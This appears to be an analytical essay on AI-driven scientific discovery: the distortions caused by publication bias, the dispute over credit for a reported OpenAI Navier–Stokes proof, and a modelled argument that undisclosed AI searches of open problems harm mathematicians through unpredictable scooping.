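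Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, proposes a measure of this distortion called the null result gap. It is the share of hypotheses in the published literature that the literature presents as successful, minus the share that are true or that replicate:

Δ = P(presented as successful | published) − P(true | published).

For psychology, Chauhan takes 92% for the first share and 36% for the second, from a project that repeated 100 studies, so the gap is 0.56. The gaps for drug discovery and cancer biology are 0.60 and 0.35. Chauhan describes all three as order-of-magnitude estimates, and they depend on which replications one uses. In a larger study of the social and behavioural sciences by Tyner and colleagues, 49% of papers held up, which would make the gap 0.43.

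The name is misleading, because both are shares of published hypotheses. If researchers publish only successes and all of them are true, the gap is zero, even if thousands of null results are missing. If researchers publish every null result but many positive findings are wrong because of poor methods, the gap is above zero. The gap measures how far the literature overstates its reliability. Missing null results are one cause of that, but we can't tell from the gap how many are missing.

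Chauhan goes on to argue that AI scientists make the distortion worse in three steps, because they retrieve positive studies more easily, summarise them too confidently, and then use automated reviewers that reward confident claims. Multiplying assumed factors of 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2 gives an "amplification index" of 2.18, while more cautious factors of 1.2, 1.15 and 1.1 give 1.52. Elsewhere the paper also multiplies the first set of factors by the gap for psychology and gets 1.22, so it uses the same name for two quantities.

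These calculations can't be evidence that amplification happens. Chauhan based the factors loosely on research about related problems, not on measurements of an AI scientist, and defined each factor as at least 1. Under that definition, no system could reduce the distortion, even one that looked up failed replications before proposing anything. Chauhan acknowledges that the factors are rough and bases the argument on the direction of the effect.

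One of Chauhan's examples is ego depletion, the theory that self-control runs down with use. A system that read only the early studies would find coherent support for the theory and might propose new experiments based on it. A large replication across many laboratories later found little support for the theory, so a system that also retrieved that study should be more cautious.

Lee proposes testing whether language models overpredict success because of the text they were trained on. The test would give models the starting details of 200 to 500 completed clinical trials and compare their predictions with the outcomes. In April 2026, Lee described the hypothesis as untested. There is some evidence that training on failures is useful. Alessandra Toniato and colleagues, whose work Lee cites, found that a language model predicted chemical reactions more accurately after they included failed reactions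 in its training.

### Published comparisons in which AI loses

Some published results are unfavorable to AI. *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier* (Manso, Fu and Thompson, 2026) collected 2,507 comparisons between analytical methods from 268 papers across 27 scientific disciplines. In 1,122 of these, a neural network replaced a conventional method. The neural network performed better at no extra cost in about 21% of cases and better at a higher cost in 46%. In the remaining third, it performed worse, or no better at a higher cost.

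AI performed the same as or worse than scientific computing, the category that includes conventional programs for fluid equations, in about 52% of comparisons, although it usually needed much less computation. This is consistent with McGreivy and Hakim, who counted whole articles. Papers in the newer collection averaged nine comparisons each, so an article can report that AI did better and still include several comparisons in which it didn't. An AI scientist that reads the results tables may therefore get a more balanced picture than one that reads only abstracts.

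Manso and colleagues also suspected that researchers might report AI's computing costs when they are low and omit them when they are high. Among the 1,122 comparisons, they found no link between whether a numerical cost was reported and whether AI had performed better than the method it replaced (p = 0.814). With a sample of this size, that result corresponds to a difference of about one percentage point in reporting rates, with a margin of error of about six points either way if the comparisons are independent. This is reasonable evidence against a large difference.

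However, the test compares cost reporting with how well AI performed, so it doesn't address the original suspicion, which was about how much AI cost. The collection also excludes papers that gave no indication of cost, and it can't include unpublished comparisons.

In the same paper, AI usually needed more computation than the traditional statistical methods it replaced, and numerical measurements of computation were available for 298 of those 825 comparisons (36%). AI usually needed less computation than scientific computing methods, and measurements were available for 137 of 297 comparisons (46%). Selective reporting would produce a difference in this direction, but there may be an innocent explanation. Researchers often replace a simulation entirely for the sake of speed, so they would naturally measure it. Separating the two explanations would require the measurements that researchers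 made but left out.

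## The Navier–Stokes proof and the mathematicians already working nearby

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. Few people outside the company had known about the search. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on a closely related problem for almost a year, and Buckmaster publicly objected to OpenAI's behavior. A computer has checked the proof in Lean, so the dispute is about credit and conduct rather than correctness.

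### What OpenAI proved

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a moving fluid. For a fluid that can't be compressed, they are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f, with ∇·u = 0,

where u is the velocity, p the pressure, ν the viscosity (internal friction) and f an outside force such as gravity. The left side of the first equation is the fluid's acceleration. The Millennium problem asks whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smoothly can develop a singularity, meaning that the speed grows without limit within a finite time. No real fluid can do this, so a singularity would mark a point where the equations stop describing one.

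OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that a singularity can form when a smooth force acts on a fluid initially at rest. A vortex spirals inward, stretching and speeding up as its core shrinks, while the total energy stays finite.

Anyone can write down a flow whose speed becomes infinite and use the equation to calculate the force f that would produce it. Normally that force would become infinite or stop being smooth. The hard part is finding a flow in which the other terms grow without limit but cancel so precisely that the remaining force is smooth.

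Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent years developing this approach. They combined an infinite sequence of well-behaved flows into one with a singularity, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains. By 2023 they had done this for a version of the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, but the force they needed was rough. Both OpenAI and the team of Buckmaster and Alpöge found ways to make the force smooth. The European Mathematical Society (2026) stressed that OpenAI's solution "does not come out of a vacuum" and follows a strategy closely related to one from Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng.

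Some specialists wish OpenAI had solved a different version of the problem. The official statement offers four versions, labelled A to D. Proving A or B would show that a fluid with no outside force always flows smoothly. Proving C or D, which allow a force, would show that smoothness can break down. OpenAI proved C and D, which settles the Millennium problem as officially stated. But most experts care about fluids without a force, so "the most important problem is unsolved," as the mathematician Luis Silvestre told Howlett in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* On September 17 three mathematicians posted a proof that OpenAI's method can't be extended to fluids without a force.

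### How the search worked

OpenAI began training a new model on August 28. On September 1 its researchers heard rumours that someone had solved two Millennium Prize Problems. They set the new model to work on all six of the prize problems then open, along with "a few other high-impact problems". "We didn't expect it to solve any," OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026).

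The agents worked in groups and could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and message others in their group. For Navier–Stokes, the researchers gave versions A and B to some groups and C and D to others. They also assigned easier problems, including whether the Euler equations can develop a singularity with no outside force. Nearly 100 agents solved the Euler problem in about 50 hours.

After this success, the researchers moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. When a further-trained version of the model became available, they switched to it. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to pass the most useful insights from each group to the others. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once. It finished on September 5, about 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another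 17 hours to write and check the Lean version.

### What "solved in 88 hours" leaves out

OpenAI tried six Millennium problems and solved one, a success rate of 17%. The five it did not solve in this effort included the Riemann hypothesis and P versus NP. We can learn little from these failures about what the model could do, because OpenAI moved agents away from those problems partway through. If the Euler group started at the beginning, the other five problems had full effort for only about two days.

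The groups working on versions A and B of Navier–Stokes also failed, as far as OpenAI has disclosed. Success on C and D didn't rule out success on A and B, since a fluid could develop a singularity under an outside force and still always flow smoothly without that force. OpenAI has not named the other high-impact problems or any easier problem besides Euler, so outsiders can't calculate a success rate for the whole search.

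The 88 hours are also elapsed time, not total work. Ten thousand agents running for all 88 hours would do 880,000 hours of work, or about 100 years. The true total is lower because OpenAI increased the number of agents during the run.

On a press call, OpenAI executives put the cost of solving the problem in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison (2026), in a post also titled *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, roughly estimated that the whole effort's 300 billion output tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At the same price, the 130 billion tokens for Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million, which is consistent with the estimate of several million dollars that OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck gave Quanta. The remaining $8.5 million would cover everything else, including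 the five unsolved Millennium problems.

These figures are rough because the internal model's running costs are unknown and may differ a lot from Astra's price. They also exclude the cost of training the model and the cost of processing the text the agents read, which could be large after 4.9 million messages.

People did more than give the model the problem. In his first message to Alpöge, Bubeck wrote that the model had produced the proof "with very little human input". Buckmaster says this turned out not to be true, and OpenAI's own account describes researchers choosing which problems to favour and carrying ideas between groups. "Our role was like a bumble bee," OpenAI's Dan Roberts said in The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026). Bubeck has said that nobody on the team had research-level expertise in fluid dynamics, so the mathematical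 ideas could still have come almost entirely from the agents and the papers they read. But a model given only the problem statement might have needed more than 88 hours to find the proof, or might not have found it.

### The week in dates

Buckmaster and Alpöge used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex to work on fluid equations with a smooth outside force. They solved the problem for the Euler equations (usually called "forced Euler") and for two related systems. Buckmaster described the collaboration as purely personal, with no official involvement from either employer. When they released the results, he published a four-page statement about his dealings with OpenAI. eChai Ventures' *The Navier-Stokes Week* (2026) collects it with many of the posts that followed. The dates below come from his statement and OpenAI's announcement.

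| Date in 2026 | Event | Whose account |
|---|---|---|
| August 15 | Buckmaster and Alpöge obtain their forced Euler result | Buckmaster |
| August 22 | They verify the proof in Lean | Buckmaster |
| August 28 | OpenAI starts training its new model | OpenAI |
| September 1 | OpenAI hears the rumours and begins its search | OpenAI |
| September 3 | Buckmaster emails a mathematician at OpenAI to say that he and Alpöge will soon post results; the reply asks for details "to avoid competing" and offers computing power | Buckmaster |
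| September 5 | The agents find the Navier–Stokes proof | OpenAI |
| September 6 | OpenAI finishes the Lean check and contacts the pair; Bubeck and a colleague speak to Buckmaster twice | Both |
| September 7 | Just before midnight, the pair release their results and Buckmaster publishes his statement | Buckmaster |
| September 8 | OpenAI publishes its proof | OpenAI |

Both sides agree that OpenAI sent its first prompt after the rumours. Buckmaster writes that he asked on the calls when it was sent and did not get a direct answer for some time. The OpenAI researchers eventually agreed that they had sent it in the previous few days, after information about the pair's work had reached the company. The date OpenAI later published, September 1, fits this.

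Accounts of what OpenAI knew differ. OpenAI says that it realised only later that the rumour was about Buckmaster and Alpöge, and that until September 6 it believed the two had solved Navier–Stokes too. TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* reports Bubeck's claim that Alpöge had contacted an OpenAI employee unprompted on Wednesday of that week. Bubeck also said that Alpöge's posts on X had made the project look at least partly like an Anthropic effort.

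### The offers of credit

Buckmaster says OpenAI made two proposals on the calls. Under the first, he and Alpöge would post their Euler result, and OpenAI would post its Navier–Stokes result the next day. Under the second, Buckmaster alone would write the paper presenting the Navier–Stokes result and acknowledge that an OpenAI model had found it. He says Bubeck "twice asserted that he wanted Levent removed from authorship" because Alpöge worked at Anthropic. Buckmaster declined both proposals.

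Bubeck replied that he "never ever" asked to remove Alpöge as an author of Alpöge's own work. He said one option was for Buckmaster to be lead author on a rewrite of OpenAI's proof, and he thought it would be inappropriate for an Anthropic employee to be an author of OpenAI's work. He also pointed out that the pair had used internal Anthropic models on their Euler proof. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had offered to let the pair publish first and to suggest that they receive the prize.

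These accounts have more in common than they seem to. The second proposal in Buckmaster's statement and Bubeck's comments are both about the paper on OpenAI's proof. Nobody disputes that OpenAI was willing to have Buckmaster as an author but not Alpöge. The two sides disagree about whether this was a generous offer with an awkward condition or an attempt to split up two collaborators.

Buckmaster said on the calls that he would go public if OpenAI released its result as proposed. By his account, the reply was "Why would you ruin your career?" Bubeck apologised for an "extremely poor choice of words" and says he took the remark back immediately. Alpöge wasn't on the calls but later wrote that he had overheard a loud conversation in the hallway.

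People online quickly combined three complaints about OpenAI: that it had overtaken other researchers with a search they didn't know about, that it had started that search because of a rumour about their success, and that it might have benefited from their private drafts. The evidence for these complaints differs greatly.

### Being overtaken by an unknown search

OpenAI did not announce on September 1 that it was trying every open Millennium problem, and Buckmaster learned on September 6 that its model had a proof of Navier–Stokes. Both facts are undisputed, and they would justify a complaint even if OpenAI had never heard of him.

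Other researchers' experience that week illustrates this complaint more clearly, because nobody has suggested that OpenAI heard rumours about their work or had their drafts. Anima Anandkumar's group at Caltech had spent much of 2026 looking for a singularity in the Euler equations without an outside force. The group posted its result within three hours of Buckmaster and Alpöge's. Tao thought the group's result still lacked a rigorous proof of stability, which could take enormous further effort. Later that day, OpenAI announced that about 100 of its agents had settled an unforced Euler problem in two days, as a step towards something else.

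Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published their methods, so anyone could build on them, but neither mathematician had any warning that two teams were about to complete their programme with AI. "It would have been nice to do this ourselves," Martínez-Zoroa told Quanta.

Buckmaster and Alpöge's loss is harder to assess. OpenAI acknowledges that they were first on forced Euler. They also believed they had a proof for an easier version of Navier–Stokes with weaker friction, but had not finished checking it in Lean. Tao saw nothing in principle to stop their method from reaching the full equations. They might well have solved the Millennium problem themselves within months, though it could also have taken years.

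The pair certainly lost the time to write up their work properly. Buckmaster had hoped to spend weeks turning the AI-generated arguments into readable papers. He wrote that the Euler paper "can only be described as AI slop" and apologised for it, blaming outside pressure. Mathematicians who want to understand the result have a worse paper to read. Announcing the search on September 1 would have warned the pair earlier, but it might have made them rush more.

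### A search prompted by a rumour

OpenAI itself reported that a rumour set off the search, so the evidence for this is as good as it could be. "We were curious if ours could do it too," Altman wrote. It is still unclear how much the researchers learned from the rumour.

The rumor was mostly wrong. Elliot Glazer, who runs mathematics at Epoch AI, spent a weekend trying to trace it, but none of the OpenAI employees who had spread it could name a source outside the company. He later heard that in the original version, Claude had proved both Navier–Stokes and the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem, to be true. Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved neither. For Navier–Stokes, "true" would normally mean that flows always stay smooth, the opposite of what OpenAI later proved. A researcher who believed this version would have started on statements A and B.

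This makes it less likely that the rumour gave away the pair's method. Buckmaster is suspicious because very few people were working with a smooth outside force, and he doubts that a model given only the problem statement would choose this direction within days. "When I heard 'forced,' it was a bright red flag," he wrote. But the official problem allows a force in versions C and D. OpenAI says it gave all four versions to its agents, which could also read Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's published papers. The economist Kevin Bryan wrote on X that OpenAI had followed a path based partly on rumours of a strategy that might work, but OpenAI's account doesn't support this.

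The rumour may still have influenced which problem OpenAI favoured. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI focused on Navier–Stokes after hearing that other mathematicians were doing similar research, but OpenAI attributes the shift to its Euler result. If the Euler group started with the first agents, its 50 hours ended on September 3 or 4, around the time Buckmaster's email arrived. In the version he published, Buckmaster mentions neither a problem nor a method, although anyone who looked him up would have learned that he studies fluids. The timing means that OpenAI knew of a competing project at least a day before its agents finished, but it doesn't show that the email had any effect.

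Even a false rumour can be useful if it suggests a problem is within reach. As the other five Millennium problems show, a company can spend a lot without getting an answer, so a hint about where AI has succeeded is valuable. Willison compares this to computer security, where a rumour of an unpatched flaw can be enough for someone to send agents to find it. Gizmodo's *The Fight Over OpenAI’s Math Breakthrough* quotes a post in which Tao drew a similar lesson, warning that researchers may stop sharing promising directions.

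### Possible use of private drafts

This is the most serious of the three complaints and the one with the weakest evidence. Buckmaster says that he and Alpöge put all their drafts into Codex throughout the project. On the calls, he asked whether OpenAI's model had access to those sessions or had trained on them. He was told that the model did not look up user data. He asked again about training and got no answer. He wrote that he did not know whether OpenAI had used their data and that he was not accusing anyone.

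In its published answer, OpenAI says that its researchers and agents did not see any of the pair's work before its release, and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. But it adds that, "while unlikely, we cannot rule out that de-identified data" (data stripped of details that show whose it is) from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. Alpöge gave OpenAI "props" for admitting this.

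Whether the drafts could have entered the training data depends on the kind of account the pair used. Axios reports that OpenAI doesn't train on enterprise customers' data by default, and that people with personal ChatGPT accounts can opt out. *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) adds that the same opt-out applies to personal Codex content. Buckmaster paid for the tools from his research funds, but that doesn't show which plan he had or what settings he chose.

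After reading that OpenAI had been training the model since August 28, Buckmaster wrote that the company was "openly admitting" to using training data from after he and Alpöge had found their result. But OpenAI gave only the date when training began, not the dates of the data. A model that starts training in late August could have learned from drafts written in mid-August, or only from older text.

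The proofs offer mixed evidence. OpenAI's Euler result, unlike the pair's, is for a fluid with no outside force, and Bubeck said the model reached it by totally different means. He conceded that the Navier–Stokes proof follows a method similar to theirs, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's published work could explain that similarity even if no private drafts were used.

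When Alpöge began reading OpenAI's proof, he thought it looked more like an unpublished Euler proof by him and Buckmaster than like the one they had just released. If OpenAI's proof and the unpublished one share details missing from the earlier literature, that would be a reason to look harder at the training data. So far this is one mathematician's first impression of a 166-page paper, and two teams extending the same published method could easily arrive at similar constructions.

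TNW lists evidence that would help settle the matter: which products and plans the pair used, whether OpenAI could train on that data, and the agents' logs. The logs would show which papers the agents read and how they arrived at the construction but, like the logs of DeepMind's Erdős sweep, they could not rule out an idea the model learned in training. The account settings could be more conclusive, because if they excluded the drafts from training and OpenAI followed its own rules, the drafts could not have reached the model through the pair's accounts. If the settings allowed training, OpenAI would still need to check whether the drafts were in the data, which may be difficult once it has removed the names.

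## Why unpredictable scooping makes undisclosed search harmful

A developer that searches thousands of problems without naming them can affect many more people than the two mathematicians in the Navier–Stokes dispute, including some whose problems its model never solves. The argument has five steps:

1. A research project in mathematics often takes years, and much of the reward goes to whoever publishes the result first.
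2. A developer with a strong model can try thousands of open problems at once, and may solve any of them within hours.
3. If the developer keeps its targets and failures private, an outside researcher can't tell whether a problem is about to fall, has already resisted the model or was never tried.
4. The researcher must therefore treat every project as being at risk, even though the model can't solve most of the problems.
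5. To limit the risk, people choose shorter projects, publish too early or stop telling colleagues what they are working on.

Some of this harm would remain under full disclosure, because a model can beat a mathematician to a result whether or not the developer announced the attempt. Secrecy also harms people who were never at risk of being scooped.

### The cost of coming second

Scientists have long made the same discoveries independently, as Newton and Leibniz did with calculus, and they still start long projects knowing that a rival might finish first. If losing such a race does them little harm, the argument fails, because its first step assumes that the harm is significant.

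The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein measured how being scooped affects scientists in *Scooped!* (2025). They studied structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Researchers deposit each finished structure in a shared archive, the Protein Data Bank, which normally keeps it confidential until they publish. When two teams had deposited the same structure before either deposit became public, Hill and Stein knew that the teams had worked independently, and they could compare the team that came first with the team that was scooped.

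The losing teams were slightly less likely to publish at all and 18% less likely to publish in a leading journal, and their papers received about a fifth fewer citations. The effect on their later careers was modest. Hill and Stein also surveyed structural biologists, who expected a larger penalty than the data showed.

The penalty is probably larger in mathematics. The losing teams in Hill and Stein's study had finished their projects, so they had something to publish. A mathematician who is two years into a three-year project when someone else's proof appears may have only a few partial results. A second team's protein structure also helps to confirm the first, whereas a second proof adds almost no confidence to a theorem that Lean has already checked. The second proof has to offer a new method or a clearer explanation. Many of OpenAI's papers are hard to read, so clearer explanations may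 be quite valuable for now.

Ordinary rivals are also easier to see. Specialists meet at conferences, hear who is working on what, and sometimes agree to publish together or divide up a problem. An AI developer can enter a field without a specialist on its staff, as OpenAI did with fluid dynamics, so a mathematician who asks around may not hear about its work.

### The survival of a long project

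A simple model shows why long projects suffer most. Suppose outside searches solve open problems at a constant hazard rate h per year. In any short period dt, a search solves a given problem with probability h × dt if nobody has solved it before. The probability that a project lasting T years finishes first is then

e^(−hT).

With h = 0.3, the chance of being scooped within a year is 26%, and the chance of completing a three-year project without being scooped is e^(−0.9), or 41%.

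| Hazard rate per year | 6-month project | 1-year project | 3-year project | 5-year project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95% | 90% | 74% | 61% |
| 0.3 | 86% | 74% | 41% | 22% |
| 1.0 | 61% | 37% | 5% | under 1% |

Nobody has measured the hazard rate h for mathematics, but OpenAI's October release allows a rough estimate. According to Leech and colleagues, it covered 18% of the 500 top-ranked open problems. One such release a year would make h about 0.2 for famous problems, and two would make it about 0.4. The rate would fall as models solved the easier problems, unless the models kept improving. It should also be lower for obscure problems, which OpenAI's model solved less often.

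Suppose a researcher can spend three years on one long project or on six six-month projects worth one unit of credit each. With no outside search, the long project is the better choice if it is worth more than six units. With h = 0.3, each short project survives with probability 86%, so the six together earn 5.2 units on average. The long project survives only 41% of the time, so it must be worth more than 12.7 units to be the better choice.

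The threshold of 12.7 units assumes that a researcher who comes second gets nothing. If second place is worth half as much as first, the threshold falls to 7.9. If it is worth 80% as much, roughly in line with the citation penalty in structural biology, the threshold falls to 6.6. How much the risk discourages long projects therefore depends as much on the value of second place as on the hazard rate.

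Secrecy matters because the risk of being scooped varies widely between problems, and the average doesn't show which ones are risky. Suppose 100 researchers each start a three-year project, and outside AI searches will solve 59 of the problems before the researchers finish. If nobody can tell which 59, only 41 researchers come first. If everyone knew from the start, the other 59 could choose safer problems and nearly all 100 could come first, even though the AI would solve the same 59 problems. Developers can't offer this much foresight because they don't know what their future models will solve, but they do know which problems they have tried with their present models and where those models failed.

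### Pressure to rush and to hide

A researcher who already has the main idea can still reduce the risk of being scooped by spending less time developing it. *Researcher's Dilemma* (2017), by Catherine Bobtcheff, Jérôme Bolte and Thomas Mariotti, models this choice. In the model, two researchers work on the same question, and each may privately have a breakthrough. A researcher who has one must decide how long to improve the work before publishing, without knowing whether the other has one too.

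The choice is easiest to see with a constant hazard rate. Suppose the work is worth v(m) after m years of improvement, and a rival may publish first at rate h. The researcher maximises e^(−hm) × v(m), which means publishing when

v′(m)/v(m) = h.

The researcher should stop when the percentage gain in the work's value from another month equals the chance of being scooped in that month. If value grows with the square root of time, the best m is 1/(2h), where h is the hazard rate. A hazard rate of 0.3 per year gives 20 months of improvement. A rate of 0.6 gives ten, which lowers the value of the published work by about 29%. Bobtcheff and her co-authors let the risk depend on what the rival does, so when one researcher hurries, the other has a reason to hurry too.

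Hill and Stein's *Race to the Bottom* (2025) tested a similar model on the Protein Data Bank, which has objective measures of quality for each structure. Proteins that looked most promising in advance attracted more competition, and researchers finished their structures faster but at lower quality. The pattern was weaker among scientists in publicly funded consortia, whose jobs depended less on publishing first. This difference supports the view that the race itself lowered quality, and not just that important proteins are harder to work on.

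The biologists Hill and Stein studied rushed the projects they expected others to want. Undisclosed AI search could spread the same pressure to mathematicians working on obscure problems, who would normally expect years without competition. No one has made a comparable study of mathematics, so it is uncertain how strongly they would respond. The forced Euler paper, which Buckmaster apologised for releasing in a poor state, is one clear example of haste.

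Oum Sang-il, a combinatorialist at South Korea's Institute for Basic Science, says in the Korean news report *수학 벤치마크하는 AI, 심각하다* (정, 2026) that mathematicians traditionally don't hurry even after writing a paper. They think further, improve it, and then give talks so that others can develop the ideas too. Oum fears that trying huge numbers of problems at once and solving a few will cut off mathematics' young shoots and leave a wasteland.

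Secrecy among mathematicians is harder to measure, because people who stop sharing ideas don't usually announce it. Tao warned of such secrecy after the Navier–Stokes dispute. If it happened, it would encourage more secrecy, because each mathematician who hides a project becomes another unseen competitor for everyone else.

### Failed attempts as information

A published list of failures would help because a strong model's failure is evidence that a problem is hard for AI. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. Call a problem "within reach" if the current generation of models could solve it with a reasonable amount of computing. Suppose that 15% of the problems on a developer's list are within reach, and that one attempt solves such a problem 62% of the time. The developer then solves 9.3% of the list, as OpenAI did in October. For a problem that the model tried and failed to solve,

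P(within reach | failed) = P(failed | within reach) × P(within reach) / P(failed) = (0.38 × 0.15) / 0.907 = 6.3%.

The failure cuts the chance that the problem is within reach from 15% to 6.3%. The 15% and the 62% are guesses that fit the known success rate, but whatever the exact numbers, a failure makes a problem look safer as long as the model had some chance of solving it.

More effort makes a failure more informative. If the model fails three times and its attempts are independent, the chance that the problem is within reach drops below 1%. Real attempts are rarely independent, so the true figure is probably between 1% and 6.3%. A useful list would therefore include the model and the amount of computing the developer used on each problem.

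A supervisor could use the list to choose between two equally interesting thesis problems, and a mathematician with several half-finished projects could decide which to finish slowly and which to publish soon. Researchers could also avoid paying to repeat a failed search. Without the list, a hundred people might each send the same problem to a model that has already failed on it.

Researchers can produce some of this information themselves, at least when the strongest models are public. A mathematician with a subscription can try a problem on one before spending three years on it. But until a developer releases a model, only the developer can find out which problems it can't solve. OpenAI wrote in October that it was working to release the model behind the new results responsibly.

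A stronger model erodes the value of the list. Suppose the next one brings 15% of the previously unreachable problems within reach. For a problem on the list of failures, the chance of being within reach rises from 6.3% to

0.063 + (0.937 × 0.15) = 20%,

which is higher than the 15% at the start. A problem that nobody has tried is now at 28%, though, so the list is still useful for comparing problems after it has stopped showing that any of them is safe. This assumes that the new model finds the same sorts of problem difficult. If it works in a very different way, the old failures may be worth little.

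This can happen quickly. A month before OpenAI announced its ten problems in August, Yuen tried GPT-5.5 on one of them, and it made little progress. On October 26, less than three weeks after OpenAI's large release, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced three more discoveries. One was that the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how long certain logic problems take to solve, is false. Without a list of the 3,628 problems that the model failed to solve in the earlier release, outsiders can't tell whether the three discoveries solved any of them.

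A list of failures can't make a three-year project safe to work on, because several generations of models will appear before it ends. The list helps more with choosing a project that will take months, or with deciding whether to spend another half-year polishing one that is nearly done.

Publishing targets could also start races to solve them. If a company lists the problems its model failed to solve, a rival has an obvious way to show that its own model is better, and mathematicians working on those problems would then face more competition. A rumour was enough to prompt OpenAI to begin its September search, but that was a rumour of success. News of failure should attract fewer people, unless they have a stronger model.

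The danger is greater if a developer announces its targets before starting the search. Mathematicians who are close to finishing might rush to publish, and competitors could start the same search on the same day. Publishing the failures afterwards avoids this, since there is no longer a search to race against, but researchers get less warning in exchange for the lower risk of panic.

### The two weeks of unnamed results

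For 15 days in the autumn of 2026, mathematicians knew that an AI had solved many open problems but not which ones. On September 21, OpenAI announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that its new model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems "across most areas of mathematics", in addition to Navier–Stokes, but did not list them. It published its results on 372 problems on October 6.

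OpenAI had a reason to wait. It wrote that the model's pace had surprised its mathematicians and led to discussions about how to prepare the field. It had approached several outside mathematicians about forming an advisory board, but with the company's agreement they instead set up an independent group of nine, hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (2026) announced itself on the same day and said its immediate task was to advise OpenAI on how to coordinate the release. It asked mathematicians to send their views "as soon as possible".

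Much of mathematicians' public writing during those weeks was about how the release should work. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Martin Hairer (2026), who won the Fields Medal in 2014, described widespread speculation about the group and a "torrent of misinformation". He stressed that the members were unpaid and free to speak publicly, apart from "the obvious confidentiality requirements". A mathematician who posts as theHigherGeometer (2026) wrote on October 2 that they wouldn't have minded a company releasing everything it had solved, provided it did so humbly and asked for help in making sense of it. They could also be patient if that would ease tensions.

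These posts don't record anyone dropping a project or hurrying to finish one. The uncertainty about careers also predates the announcement. On September 15, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that he no longer had any idea what to tell graduate students about the jobs that might await them. So the episode illustrates the uncertainty in the third and fourth steps of the argument well, but it provides little evidence that people changed their behaviour, as the fifth step claims.

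Most mathematicians were unlikely to be working on one of the unnamed problems. Even if a researcher's problem was among the roughly 4,000 that OpenAI eventually reported trying, the chance that it was one of the 100 solved was about 2.5%. By October 6 that chance had risen to 9.3%, counting partial results, and to about twice that for the top-ranked problems. But on September 21 nobody outside OpenAI could have calculated any of these figures, because OpenAI had not yet disclosed how many problems it had tried.

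The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz was working on one of the famous problems, Subhash Khot's Unique Games Conjecture. It implies that for many optimisation problems it is extremely hard to find an approximate answer even slightly better than a standard method gives. Her husband, Aaronson, writes that she had been working towards a proof for as long as they had known each other. The release contained a proof, with a version checked in Lean. Their nine-year-old son told her that a robot had solved the problem she had worked on for her whole career.

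OpenAI's manuscript of that proof is dated September 23, so the company had it for up to 13 days before Moshkovitz could see it. If OpenAI had named the problem immediately, it would have saved her at most two weeks of work, after she had already spent years on it. Nearly all of her loss came from the search succeeding, and no disclosure rule could have prevented that loss. A warning a year earlier might have helped more, but no developer could have given one.

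Moshkovitz may still have something to add. She found the paper almost impossible to read without AI help and called its central construction "alien craziness", but she thinks there may be another proof with a more natural construction. Aaronson also mentions that she can feel vindicated, because she had always believed the conjecture while many of her colleagues doubted it.

Other mathematicians found their own ideas in the results. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer reports that a technique from two papers, one written with Sabine Braun, appears in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems. He was "stunned" and called the solutions deeply creative. Someone in this position has lost the chance to solve those problems but has learned that the technique is more powerful than was known.

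OpenAI could have named the solved problems on September 21 and published the proofs later. That would have spared people two weeks of guessing, and a list doesn't need the careful writing that a proof does. But it would also have told rivals which problems AI could now solve, and some mathematicians might have hurried to publish their own proofs first. The list would have gone out of date quickly, since OpenAI went from "more than 100" solved problems to about 234 full solutions and 138 partial results in 15 days.

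Nobody outside knew on September 21 that the wait would be only two weeks. A student choosing a thesis topic that month had to decide without knowing whether the list would appear in October or the following spring. An announcement with a publication date would have removed most of that uncertainty without naming any of the problems.

### Whether careers should matter

Even someone who accepts all of this could object that mathematics doesn't exist to give mathematicians careers. Aaronson considers it "totally untenable" to ask that nobody spoil mathematicians' fun by solving open problems with AI. Anyone may try to solve a mathematical problem, even a hated corporation, and no one could enforce a ban once everyone with a subscription has these abilities. When a newly formed group, the Association for Human Mathematics, complained that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done",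 Aaronson replied by imagining Hardy saying the same thing to Ramanujan.

Aaronson is right that society gains from earlier answers, so the scooping argument is not a reason to stop searching. One of the October results settled a question about quantum computing that he and Greg Kuperberg had posed in 2007, and the answer was the opposite of what most people expected. Anyone who had spent the next three years trying to prove the expected answer would have failed. But society would gain just as much from these theorems if OpenAI also published its failures.

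The harm extends beyond mathematicians' careers. OpenAI's model failed on about nine in ten problems, and people are still needed to solve many of those, at least until stronger models arrive. If fear of being scooped drives mathematicians away from long projects in general, they will abandon some problems that AI can't solve, and everyone will wait longer for the answers.

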